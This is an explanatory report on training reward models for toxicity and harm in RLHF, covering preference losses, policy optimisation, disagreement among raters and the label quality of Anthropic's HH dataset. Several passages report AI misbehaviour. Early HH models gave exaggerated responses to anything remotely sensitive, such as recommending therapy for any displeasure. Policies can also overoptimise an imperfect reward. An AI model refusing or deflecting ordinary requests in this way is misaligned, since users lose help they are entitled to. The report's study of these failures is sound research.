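# Reward modelling for toxicity and other hard-to-define targets in RLHF

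## How RLHF learns from comparisons, and why it is used for targets nobody can write down

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two outputs and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each output a score, and the AI system then learns to produce outputs that score well. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use RLHF to make their models more helpful and less likely to produce abuse or assist with harmful plans.

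Toxicity is a natural candidate for RLHF because no definition of it is accepted by everyone. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but it has no agreed rule for checking whether a remark is toxic, although most readers will have an opinion once they see the remark. A hard-to-specify target is a property like this, which people can often judge in examples but cannot state as an agreed rule. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF emerged mainly to solve problems of this sort.

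### Recognising a result without defining it

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Somebody has to write the function that computes the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the intention will often reward unwanted behaviour. A known alternative was for a person to demonstrate the task, so that the system could imitate them or infer the goal. But people cannot demonstrate everything they can recognise, such as the right way to move a many-jointed body unlike their own.

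A person only had to watch two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices while the system trained to maximize that reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. On eight robotics tasks with a true reward function hidden from the system, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were weaker. With human answers, the system never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

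Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Archit Sharma, in Stanford's *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, gives the same reason for using comparisons with language models: absolute scores are noisy and vary between raters, between prompts and from day to day. Two raters may agree that one reply is nastier than another, even though one scores the pair 7 and 4 and the other scores them 3 and 2. The advantage is less clear when scores are reliable. When Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a perfectly consistent simulated judge, comparisons still worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently ahead on the Atari games.

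The backflip experiment supports the claim that comparisons can convey a goal that is hard to write down, but it leaves open whether they can convey a goal on which judges differ, as raters of toxicity often do. People who watch a backflip will mostly agree that it happened, and the feedback in that experiment came from the researchers themselves.

### From prompts to preference pairs

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. For a language model, feedback collection starts with a prompt, which is whatever the user typed. The model produces two responses, and a rater picks one. The record of that choice, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

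*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which then counted as the worse of the pair. The interface recorded the strength of each preference, but the researchers dropped the weakest ones and gave the rest equal weight. The researchers expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

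RLHF relies on the assumption that judging is easier than writing. Lambert illustrates this with poems in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook; someone who could not write a good poem can still say which of two is better. Models can also act as judges, and they provide much of the feedback in current training, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 1*.

### Turning choices into scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. It reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, written r. Raters never supply such numbers, so training needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For responses A and B to the same prompt,

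P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

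Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign, as Lambert does step by step in *Lecture 2*, gives the loss for one preference pair:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one. When the rejected response scores higher, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap.

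Suppose ten raters compare A and B, and six prefer A. If d is the gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss over the ten votes is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d). It is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, so the best gap is d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That equals about 70 Elo points on the conversion that Bai and colleagues use. The average loss is 0.673 at this gap, 0.693 with no gap, and 0.927 with a gap of 2, which amounts to 88% confidence in A. With a vote this close, a model that strongly favours the majority's choice therefore has a higher loss than one that scores both responses equally. For a nine-to-one vote, the best gap would be ln 9, or about 2.2. A unanimous vote has no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

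Real datasets seldom contain ten votes on one pair. In Bai and colleagues' data, each pair got one vote, from the person who held the conversation. The reward model therefore has to pool similar pairs. For a kind of pair that divides raters 60 to 40, the difference between the two responses' scores should settle at roughly 0.41.

The votes determine only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 5.41 and 5.00 fit the votes as well as −3.00 and −3.41, because adding the same constant to both scores does not change the difference, so the scale has no natural zero. If A scores 0.41 above B, we know that raters somewhat preferred A, but not whether A, B, or both are toxic.

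The same gap can also result from different kinds of disagreement. Six raters may have been sure of A and four sure of B, or all ten may have found the pair nearly equal and picked almost at random, and the gap is 0.41 either way. Casper and colleagues state the underlying assumption, that the human's desires are consistent with some reward function, and add that this framework fails to reflect reality in several ways. Lambert calls Bradley–Terry a useful approximation and not a law of nature. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted it by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. Under that assumption, the same 60/40 vote implies a gap of about 0.45. The difference is small here, but it shows that the score depends on assumptions about how raters choose as well as on their choices.

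### Training the policy

The model that RLHF trains is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce answers written by people or other models. SFT teaches the model to answer questions, where a raw language model would merely continue the text. But SFT requires somebody to produce a good answer and includes no examples of what to avoid, whereas a preference pair contains both a better response and a worse one.

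Policy optimisation then looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy writes, and π₀ is the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). A response that the policy now writes ten times as often as the starting model did contributes ln 10, about 2.3. If β is 0.1, that response has to earn 0.23 more in reward to pay for the change.

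β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for departing from the starting model. A large β keeps the policy almost unchanged, while a small β lets training push it towards any responses that score highly, including those the reward model scores wrongly. The reward model was trained on only certain kinds of response, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy's writing departs from them, so some restraint seems sensible. Developers differ in how much they rely on this penalty. Lambert calls the KL penalty the main defence against overoptimisation, which is training so hard on an imperfect reward that the reward rises while quality falls. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. Their KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty came to less than 0.1, and a reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to a preference split of about 52.5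 to 47.5.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of several algorithms that can do the optimising. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a separate network, the value model, estimates what score to expect. PPO makes a response more likely if it scored above that estimate and less likely if it scored below. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that PPO limits the size of each update by clipping the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action, which removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. Many clipped updates can still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in total.

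Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model. According to the course notes *LLM Alignment* (2025), it samples several responses to the same prompt from the policy and derives the baseline from their scores. If four responses score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the one that scored 3 becomes more likely and the one that scored 1 becomes less likely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It starts from an exact solution of the objective above, which ties the best policy to the reward, and trains the policy on the preference pairs directly:

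loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with β times a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the score. DPO is simple and takes little compute, and several open models from 2025 used it, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, thinks it can produce a solid model but not the best one, partly because it learns from a fixed dataset and not from fresh responses. The loss also depends only on the margin between the two responses, so training can reduce it while the chosen response becomes less likely, if the rejected one's probability falls faster.

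By 2026, a good deal of effort had moved to a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a direct check on the answer. This suits mathematics and code but offers little for toxicity, where there is no answer to check against, so learned reward models are still used there.

### Writing non-toxic text and labelling toxic text

Human feedback on toxicity can train a model to write text that is not toxic, or to judge whether a given text is toxic, as a filter on a comments page must. These uses are easy to confuse, and most of the evidence concerns writing. The early successes that Lambert lists for language models, including summarising, following instructions and answering questions from web pages, all involve writing.

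Training a writer and filtering comments require different things of a score. To train a writer, the score has to rank the responses to a given prompt sensibly. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt and nothing to the responses to another would not change which policy is best. It would also leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, since the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. But a filter with one cut-off for all comments would no longer work. It needs an absolute label for each comment (toxic or not), whereas a preference pair gives a relative one (worse than the other). A reward model that works perfectly will score the less vile of two vile replies higher, but its training includes no information that both should be removed.

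A reward model is already a kind of classifier, trained with the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no question to predict which of two responses the rater chose. Some of what it learns carries over to absolute labels. Bai and colleagues ran their reward model on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a set of conversations in which each reply from an AI system is labelled harmful or not harmful. The harmful replies received significantly lower scores, even though the conversations probably differed a good deal from the training data. The loss does not guarantee this result, because the test compared replies across different conversations. To use the scores as a filter, somebody would still need examples with absolute labels to choose a cut-off.

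## What "toxic" and "harmful" mean, and how far raters agree

Choosing a cut-off for a toxicity filter requires first deciding which comments count as toxic. For nearly a decade, the usual reference point has been Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit language.

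Perspective was still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Perspective's definition of toxicity will probably outlast the service, because so much research depends on it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to remove toxic text from training data.

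### Wording, readers and consequences

Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity differs from its instructions to raters. The definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive someone away, while the instructions let raters call a comment toxic on either ground alone. A crude joke between friends may be rude but drive nobody away, so it is toxic only under the instructions. Jigsaw trained Perspective on the raters' labels, so its scores reflect a broader idea of toxicity than the definition its users read.

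The link between toxicity and people leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so toxic posts seem to repel some readers and hold the attention of others. What Perspective labels toxic has also changed over time. When researchers rescored a standard set of text snippets after Jigsaw had retrained the model, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

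Definitions also differ in what the label depends on. Some labels depend on the wording, and profanity is the simplest example, since a comment either contains a swearword or does not. The documentation of Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, warns that the model scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

Other definitions, including part of Jigsaw's, concern the effect on a reader, so the right label may vary between readers. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. So were members of groups historically at risk of harassment, such as LGBTQ+ people and young adults.

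Definitions of harm often concern consequences in the world. For a small survey in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked people whether an accurate and helpful answer to a given prompt would be harmful in the real world. A rater cannot judge this from the wording alone and has to guess who is asking, what they would do with the answer, and whether they could easily find it elsewhere.

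Four cases show how far these approaches diverge:

| Case | Judged by wording | Judged by effect on a reader | Judged by consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slur quoted in order to condemn it | Toxic | Usually not, though the word may still hurt | Seldom harmful |
| A slur that members of the group use among themselves | Toxic | Not to the group, perhaps to an outsider | Seldom harmful |
| A politely worded claim that some group is inferior | Not toxic | Toxic to many in that group | Harmful if it spreads contempt |
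| Accurate information about drug doses | Not toxic | Not toxic | Depends on who asks and why |

Perspective's known errors mostly match the wording column. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective labels speech against hate as hateful, over-flags reclaimed slurs, and misses hate that relies on background knowledge. It scores each text without its context, and human raters often do the same. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compares two sets of labels for about 9,900 replies to news comments. The original raters saw each reply alone and called 7.2% toxic. Later raters, who also saw the comment it answered, called only 1.2% toxic. The raters were different people, so context may not explain the whole gap.

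### Vague, contested and absent targets

A target is vague if some cases clearly qualify, some clearly don't, and others are hard to classify. It is contested if people define it differently but each applies their own definition consistently. It is absent for a rater who has no stable view of it and answers only because the task requires an answer.

Asking the same raters the same questions twice would help distinguish between a vague target, a contested one and an absent one. If the target is vague, raters should repeat their answers on clear cases but sometimes change them on borderline ones. If it is contested, each rater should repeat their own answers even where raters disagree with each other, and hiring more raters would only measure more precisely how common each definition is. If it is absent, a rater's second answer should be largely unrelated to the first. A single round of voting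 cannot distinguish the three because any of them can produce a six-to-four split.

The quoted slur is mainly a contested case, and probably the easiest of the four to settle. Raters who judge by wording will flag it and those who judge by intent will not, but an instruction about quotation would get most of them to agree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that a ban on "offensive language" without such an instruction leaves the question open. The reclaimed slur is harder, because even a rater with good instructions needs to know who is speaking to whom.

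People disagree about whether a polite but demeaning claim can be toxic. Those who think it can have no clear threshold for how sweeping a generalisation about a group must be to count. One response is to split toxicity into narrower categories. The dataset in *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) has separate labels for condescension, dismissiveness and unfair generalisation, so raters can mark what is wrong with a polite comment without having to call it toxic.

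Drug doses can be unclear in all three ways. Painkiller doses range from the safe daily maximum to a lethal amount, with no obvious cutoff between them. Some people would give accurate doses to anyone in order to prevent overdoses, while others would withhold them. A rater who has never thought about the matter may have no view to report.

The best evidence of vagueness comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100. The raters had only two reference points, a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a question about trafficking children at 100, and were told to rely on their own values in between. They disagreed most about prompts designed to be moderately to highly harmful. One prompt that divided them asked which objects the academic literature most often records in cases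 of self-harm.

A blurred border would produce this pattern, though the scale may account for some of it, since ratings have little room to vary near 0 or 100. Li and colleagues also deliberately over-represented the middle, so the dataset does not show how often people disagree about ordinary requests. Differing definitions may also have contributed, but raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, in line with the survey by Kumar and colleagues.

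### Whether raters have a view to report

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF is often wrong to treat a rater's answer as a measurement of a preference when the question involves values. The usual procedure assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining raters' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. Much recent work challenges the third assumption, because disagreement may reflect real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two. They think researchers have to establish that the answers are preferences before asking how to combine them.

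The argument draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question months apart were only weakly related, which suggested that many of them had no opinion to report. Offering "I don't know" as an option changes survey results substantially. People also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

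Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and is only completing the task. They would exclude these answers or give them less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information but may change with the wording, so they would improve the question.
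- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, as when a rater does not read the response. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes. Only these answers are fully suitable for training, and where they conflict, developers should use methods that can represent the conflict.

Non-attitudes, which are answers with no stable preference behind them, are a sign that there is no target to measure, while genuine preferences that conflict are a sign that the target is contested. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons do measure stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one.

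Their first test uses PRISM, a dataset in which people scored replies from chatbots. They found 44 cases where the same person scored an identical exchange with the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

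These proportions describe 44 cases selected for being inconsistent, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are among raters. The researchers also classified cases partly by content, counting a greeting as a non-attitude because they could not imagine a preference about it. All 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk or factual questions. Of the four cases that involved contested values, they classified three as constructed preferences and one as the unsettled preference. PRISM is therefore good evidence that some people score greetings arbitrarily, but weak evidence that they have no view about toxicity.

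The second test used PluriHarms, which is closer to this report's subject. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts. They found seven and judged three of them to be equivalent requests in different words. When one person rated both prompts in an equivalent pair, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Wording affects some raters, but most gave similar ratings to equivalent requests. The percentages could easily change, because they come from only three pairs, which a single researcher picked out.

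Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Judging by the appendix, both figures seem to overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.19 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by half of that, or about 6.6 points.

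To label each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent raters, instead of from all raters, flipped the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent raters flipped 11. The reported 18.6% matches only the sum of the two, 28 prompts. Still, 11% is a large change for labels that developers treat as ground truth.

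Less consistent raters also tended to give lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm rating. This suggests that their errors were not just random, since random errors should largely cancel out. On this evidence, weighting all raters equally would make the combined label more lenient than the consistent raters think it should be.

The correlation may have another explanation, because this analysis measured inconsistency differently from the earlier tests. For each theme, such as self-harm, the researchers took the variance of a person's ratings across *different* prompts and divided it by the variance expected from random groups of that person's ratings. But the prompts in PluriHarms differ in severity by design. Suppose one rater gives five drug-related prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity, and another gives all five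 90. If both use the whole scale on other topics, the measure makes the first rater look inconsistent and the second consistent. The first rater is also more permissive, with a mean rating of 50 against 90. Some of the correlation could therefore come from raters who distinguish mild requests from serious ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering out or down-weighting raters labelled inconsistent improves a reward model. It could also make the model worse, which should be tested too. If these raters include people who notice differences in severity, filtering them out would discard information the model needs. Developers could not use background to screen for them in advance, since demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency.

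### Experts who apply different standards

Hiring experts does not always make ratings reliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. They had a detailed rubric, with eight criteria on five-point scales, and a 90-minute session to align their standards. Even so, the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the criteria. Researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor agreement.

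The psychiatrists' disagreement was among the widest on replies about suicide and self-harm, where scores deviated from their average by 0.60 and 0.57 points, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Their scores reflected different priorities. In interviews, one put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and a third stressed cultural context and had the strictest standards.

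The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply was clear about the limits of an AI system. The strictest psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The psychiatrist who put safety first was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that this psychiatrist gave a 4, the strictest gave 163 a 2. Both standards are clear enough to apply, so this target is contested rather than vague. An average of 3 would match neither psychiatrist's judgement. Three participants are too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists.

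Comparisons might have reduced some of this disagreement. The correlation that Jafari and colleagues report counts differences in overall strictness as disagreement, and comparisons remove those differences. But the researchers collected only scores, and comparisons would have caused another problem. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for clarity about limits. If asked which of two such replies was clearer about limits, this psychiatrist would usually have had no preference but would have had to pick one anyway. A contested target would then have produced some of the arbitrary answers that Ghafouri and colleagues worry about.

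### Inferring each rater's rule

Interviews can reveal why raters disagree, but they are slow, and people do not always know why they chose a label. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rule from the labels. They list concepts that might matter for safety, such as a mention of weapons or a chatbot changing the subject, and have a language model mark which ones occur in each conversation. They then fit a simple model to each rater's labels. The model might classify a conversation as unsafe if two particular concepts occur together or if a third occurs alone. Comparing these rules shows where two raters differ.

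To check the method, they told one copy of the language model GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules inferred from the two copies' labels showed this difference. On labels from five language models without such instructions, the rules predicted between 71% and 83% of answers, so they only approximate how a rater decides.

Oesterling and colleagues then examined DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. Some raters misunderstood the task, which was to judge the chatbot's reply, and called conversations unsafe because the *user* said something harmful. Better instructions should prevent this. Other raters called a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to what the user had said. The experts who supplied the reference labels considered such replies safe, but the policy did not specify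 which reading was right.

Groups of raters also differed. When the chatbot in one conversation suggested tea for a cough, most college-educated raters called the suggestion unsafe, while most raters with less education called it safe. Oesterling and colleagues propose training raters to address misunderstandings, rewording ambiguous policies, and deliberating about whose view should count when values differ. They concede that it can be hard to tell an ambiguous policy from a difference in values, since whoever clarifies the policy has to choose between the values. For the chatbot that changes the subject, adding one sentence to the policy would make the labels more uniform, but some raters would still think the labels were wrong.

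### Language models as toxicity raters

Some researchers will turn to language models for toxicity labels when Perspective closes. Yue and Vance tested how such models apply a definition of toxicity to 1.25 million news comments that people had already labelled. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human raters had called it toxic, and 7.6% of the comments met that threshold. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, received the same definitions as the human raters and called 22% toxic.

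Much of the excess came from the word "you". Among comments that the human majority considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without any form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, judged against the majority of the others, flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". All seven language models in the study over-flagged "you" to some degree.

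This can change what researchers conclude about online discussions. According to the human labels, comments become slightly less toxic deeper in a reply thread. Haiku's labels show them becoming more toxic, because people deeper in a thread address each other more often. Replacing "you" with third-person wording removed about two thirds of this false rise. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made the false rise larger, and so did asking it to think at length before answering.

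Overall agreement with human raters did not reveal the problem. Yue and Vance had Haiku score comments from 0 to 100, then used the scores to flag as many comments as the human majority had. Haiku agreed with people better than Google's Gemma 3 did (0.31 against 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance). Yet toxicity still rose with depth in Haiku's ratings, while it fell in Gemma's and the human raters'.

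Asking Haiku the same questions again would not have revealed the problem either. When Yue and Vance had it relabel about 60,000 comments with its original instructions, only 2.4% of its labels changed, so it would easily pass a consistency test like the one Ghafouri and colleagues applied to PRISM. They note that such tests cannot detect a rater who consistently interprets a term differently from everyone else. To find that kind of error, a developer has to compare the model's labels with people's separately for different types of comment, such as those with and without the word "you".

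## What a preference dataset records when harm is left undefined

Clearer instructions would settle some disagreements between raters, but Anthropic chose to give raters hardly any for its Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, published in 2022. HH is one of the most widely used preference datasets on harm. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reports that it had over 1,000 citations and had been used to train more than 200 models.

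### Collecting harm without a definition

The harmless part of HH came from red-teaming, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful of two replies. The conversation continued from that reply, and the other became the chosen response. Bai and colleagues had in mind both toxic language and help with harmful plans, such as robbing a bank, but they let the workers decide what counted as harm.

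"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" gives two reasons for leaving harm undefined in its HH dataset. The first is that the aim was to test a training method, not to prescribe what "harmless" means. The second is the hope that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much for the money as a smaller dataset with carefully checked labels. The first reason makes sense for a study of method, but it does not carry over to developers who later used the data to make their models safe. The second relies on pooling many people's judgements, which works when their errors are independent and cancel out. But each pair in HH got only one vote, and at an early stage about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data, so one prolific worker with an unusual idea of harm could affect many labels.

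The researchers selected workers who wrote well, expecting them to judge well too, and did not screen them for agreement. They later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs from a test set that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. The two agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suspected that this sample was worse than the rest of the data.

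The harmless part also drew on weaker models. Of its roughly 44,000 comparisons, 42,000 used a model that had not yet gone through RLHF, and none used the improved models from the last phase of the project. The helpful part includes 22,000 comparisons that used those improved models.

In Bai and colleagues' procedure, workers steered each conversation towards the worse reply. The researchers reported that the later turns therefore rarely contained a good answer to a harmful request, so models could learn only what to avoid. They would have preferred a "hostage negotiator" model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it. A flat refusal is easier to learn, since the model only has to recognise that a request is harmful. Earlier in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended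 therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this.

They planned to ask workers to choose the best reply in future, but workers in early trials sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful result.

### What the workers counted as harm

Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the red-teaming prompts by similarity and found ten main topics: racist language, offensive language, sexual content, violence, drugs, theft, other illegal activities, privacy, harmful pranks, and one they called irrelevant. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while one asked how to get a dog high and another asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

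Crowdworkers produced the variety that Bai and colleagues had hoped for, and a fixed definition might have excluded some of it. But unlike some later datasets, HH has no severity labels, so the alphabet soup pair counts as much in training as a pair about a violent crime. A single score also has to cover leaked addresses, ethnic insults and drug recipes, which Chehbouni and colleagues think need different remedies.

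Even the irrelevant prompts are open to dispute. One, "hispanic word of the day: bodywash", sets up a pun about accents, and some readers would class it as racist language.

### Less harmful is not harmless

To find out what the workers had chosen, Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations, settled on three categories, and then labelled a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen harmless conversations. They looked only at how the model had dealt with each request and did not question the workers' ideas of harm.

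Only 11.8% of the conversations were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model misunderstood, repeated the question or produced nonsense. When asked for a list of perverse words, for example, it returned a placeholder where a word should have been. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and they counted as chosen only because the alternative was worse.

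In one of these pairs, a user posing as a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The rejected reply suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The chosen reply asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to pick instead. A worker could reasonably call the rejected reply worse, but the dataset records this preference the same way it would if the chosen reply were a courteous refusal.

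The percentages depend on the researchers' own judgement, and only one of them labelled each conversation. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, Cohen's kappa was 0.50. With categories of these sizes, that means about 70% of the labels matched. One person considered a reply about Black Lives Matter harmful because it wished the movement were less confrontational, while another found it acceptable. The totals hardly moved, with 54 acceptable conversations in one pass and 60 in the other, so the overall split is more reliable than any single label. (The published totals for the second pass add up to 413, so at least one of them is wrong.)

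Other checks found similar shares of harmful choices. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, used GPT-4 to screen a test set of 2,307 pairs from HH's harmlessness data and discarded 903 (39%) as toxic. Chehbouni and colleagues also looked at BeaverTails, whose raters judged each response against 14 categories of harm before ranking it against another. Those raters had labelled 45% of the preferred responses as harmful.

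### Reading a relative label as an absolute one

A relative label cannot stand in for an absolute one. Suppose we could measure harm on a scale from 0 to 10, and the responses measure 7 and 9 in one pair and 0 and 2 in another. A careful worker marks the 9 and the 2 as more harmful. If someone then treats every chosen response as harmless and every rejected one as harmful, the 7 is labelled harmless and the 2 harmful. No cut-off can reproduce these labels, because any threshold that classes the 7 as harmless also classes the 2 as harmless. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this problem because it only requires the 7 to score better than the 9 and the 0 better than the 2.

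Alyssa Loo's project made this mistake at a 2023 hackathon, which the research group EleutherAI described on its blog. The project labelled every chosen HH response 1 and every rejected response 0, then trained two small language models as classifiers on those labels. Their accuracy was about 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.44 for harmfulness, which is worse than guessing. The work took a few hours, and 30 passes over the data may have caused overfitting, so the exact figures mean little. But a classifier that is given one response at a time is missing the response the worker compared it with.

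The same reading appears in research on direct preference optimisation (DPO). Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, wanted pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. They had GPT-4o-mini check two popular datasets, and neither fitted. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe. In single-turn conversations from HH, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, largely because most of HH concerns helpfulness, so the rejected reply is usually just less useful.

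Kumar, Smith and Yadav call the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF "effectively inverted", which overstates the problem. By their own account, the chosen response is the safer of the two, so the label ranks the pair correctly and is wrong only if it is read as saying that the chosen response is safe. They kept the pairs that met their description and trained every model on those, so their experiments do not show whether the filtering helped.

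### Can a bad example point the right way?

The best defence of HH is that the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't require the chosen response to be good. If the worker correctly identified the worse of two vile replies, the pair still contains information about what makes a reply worse. A policy might even extrapolate from worse to better and produce responses better than any in the data.

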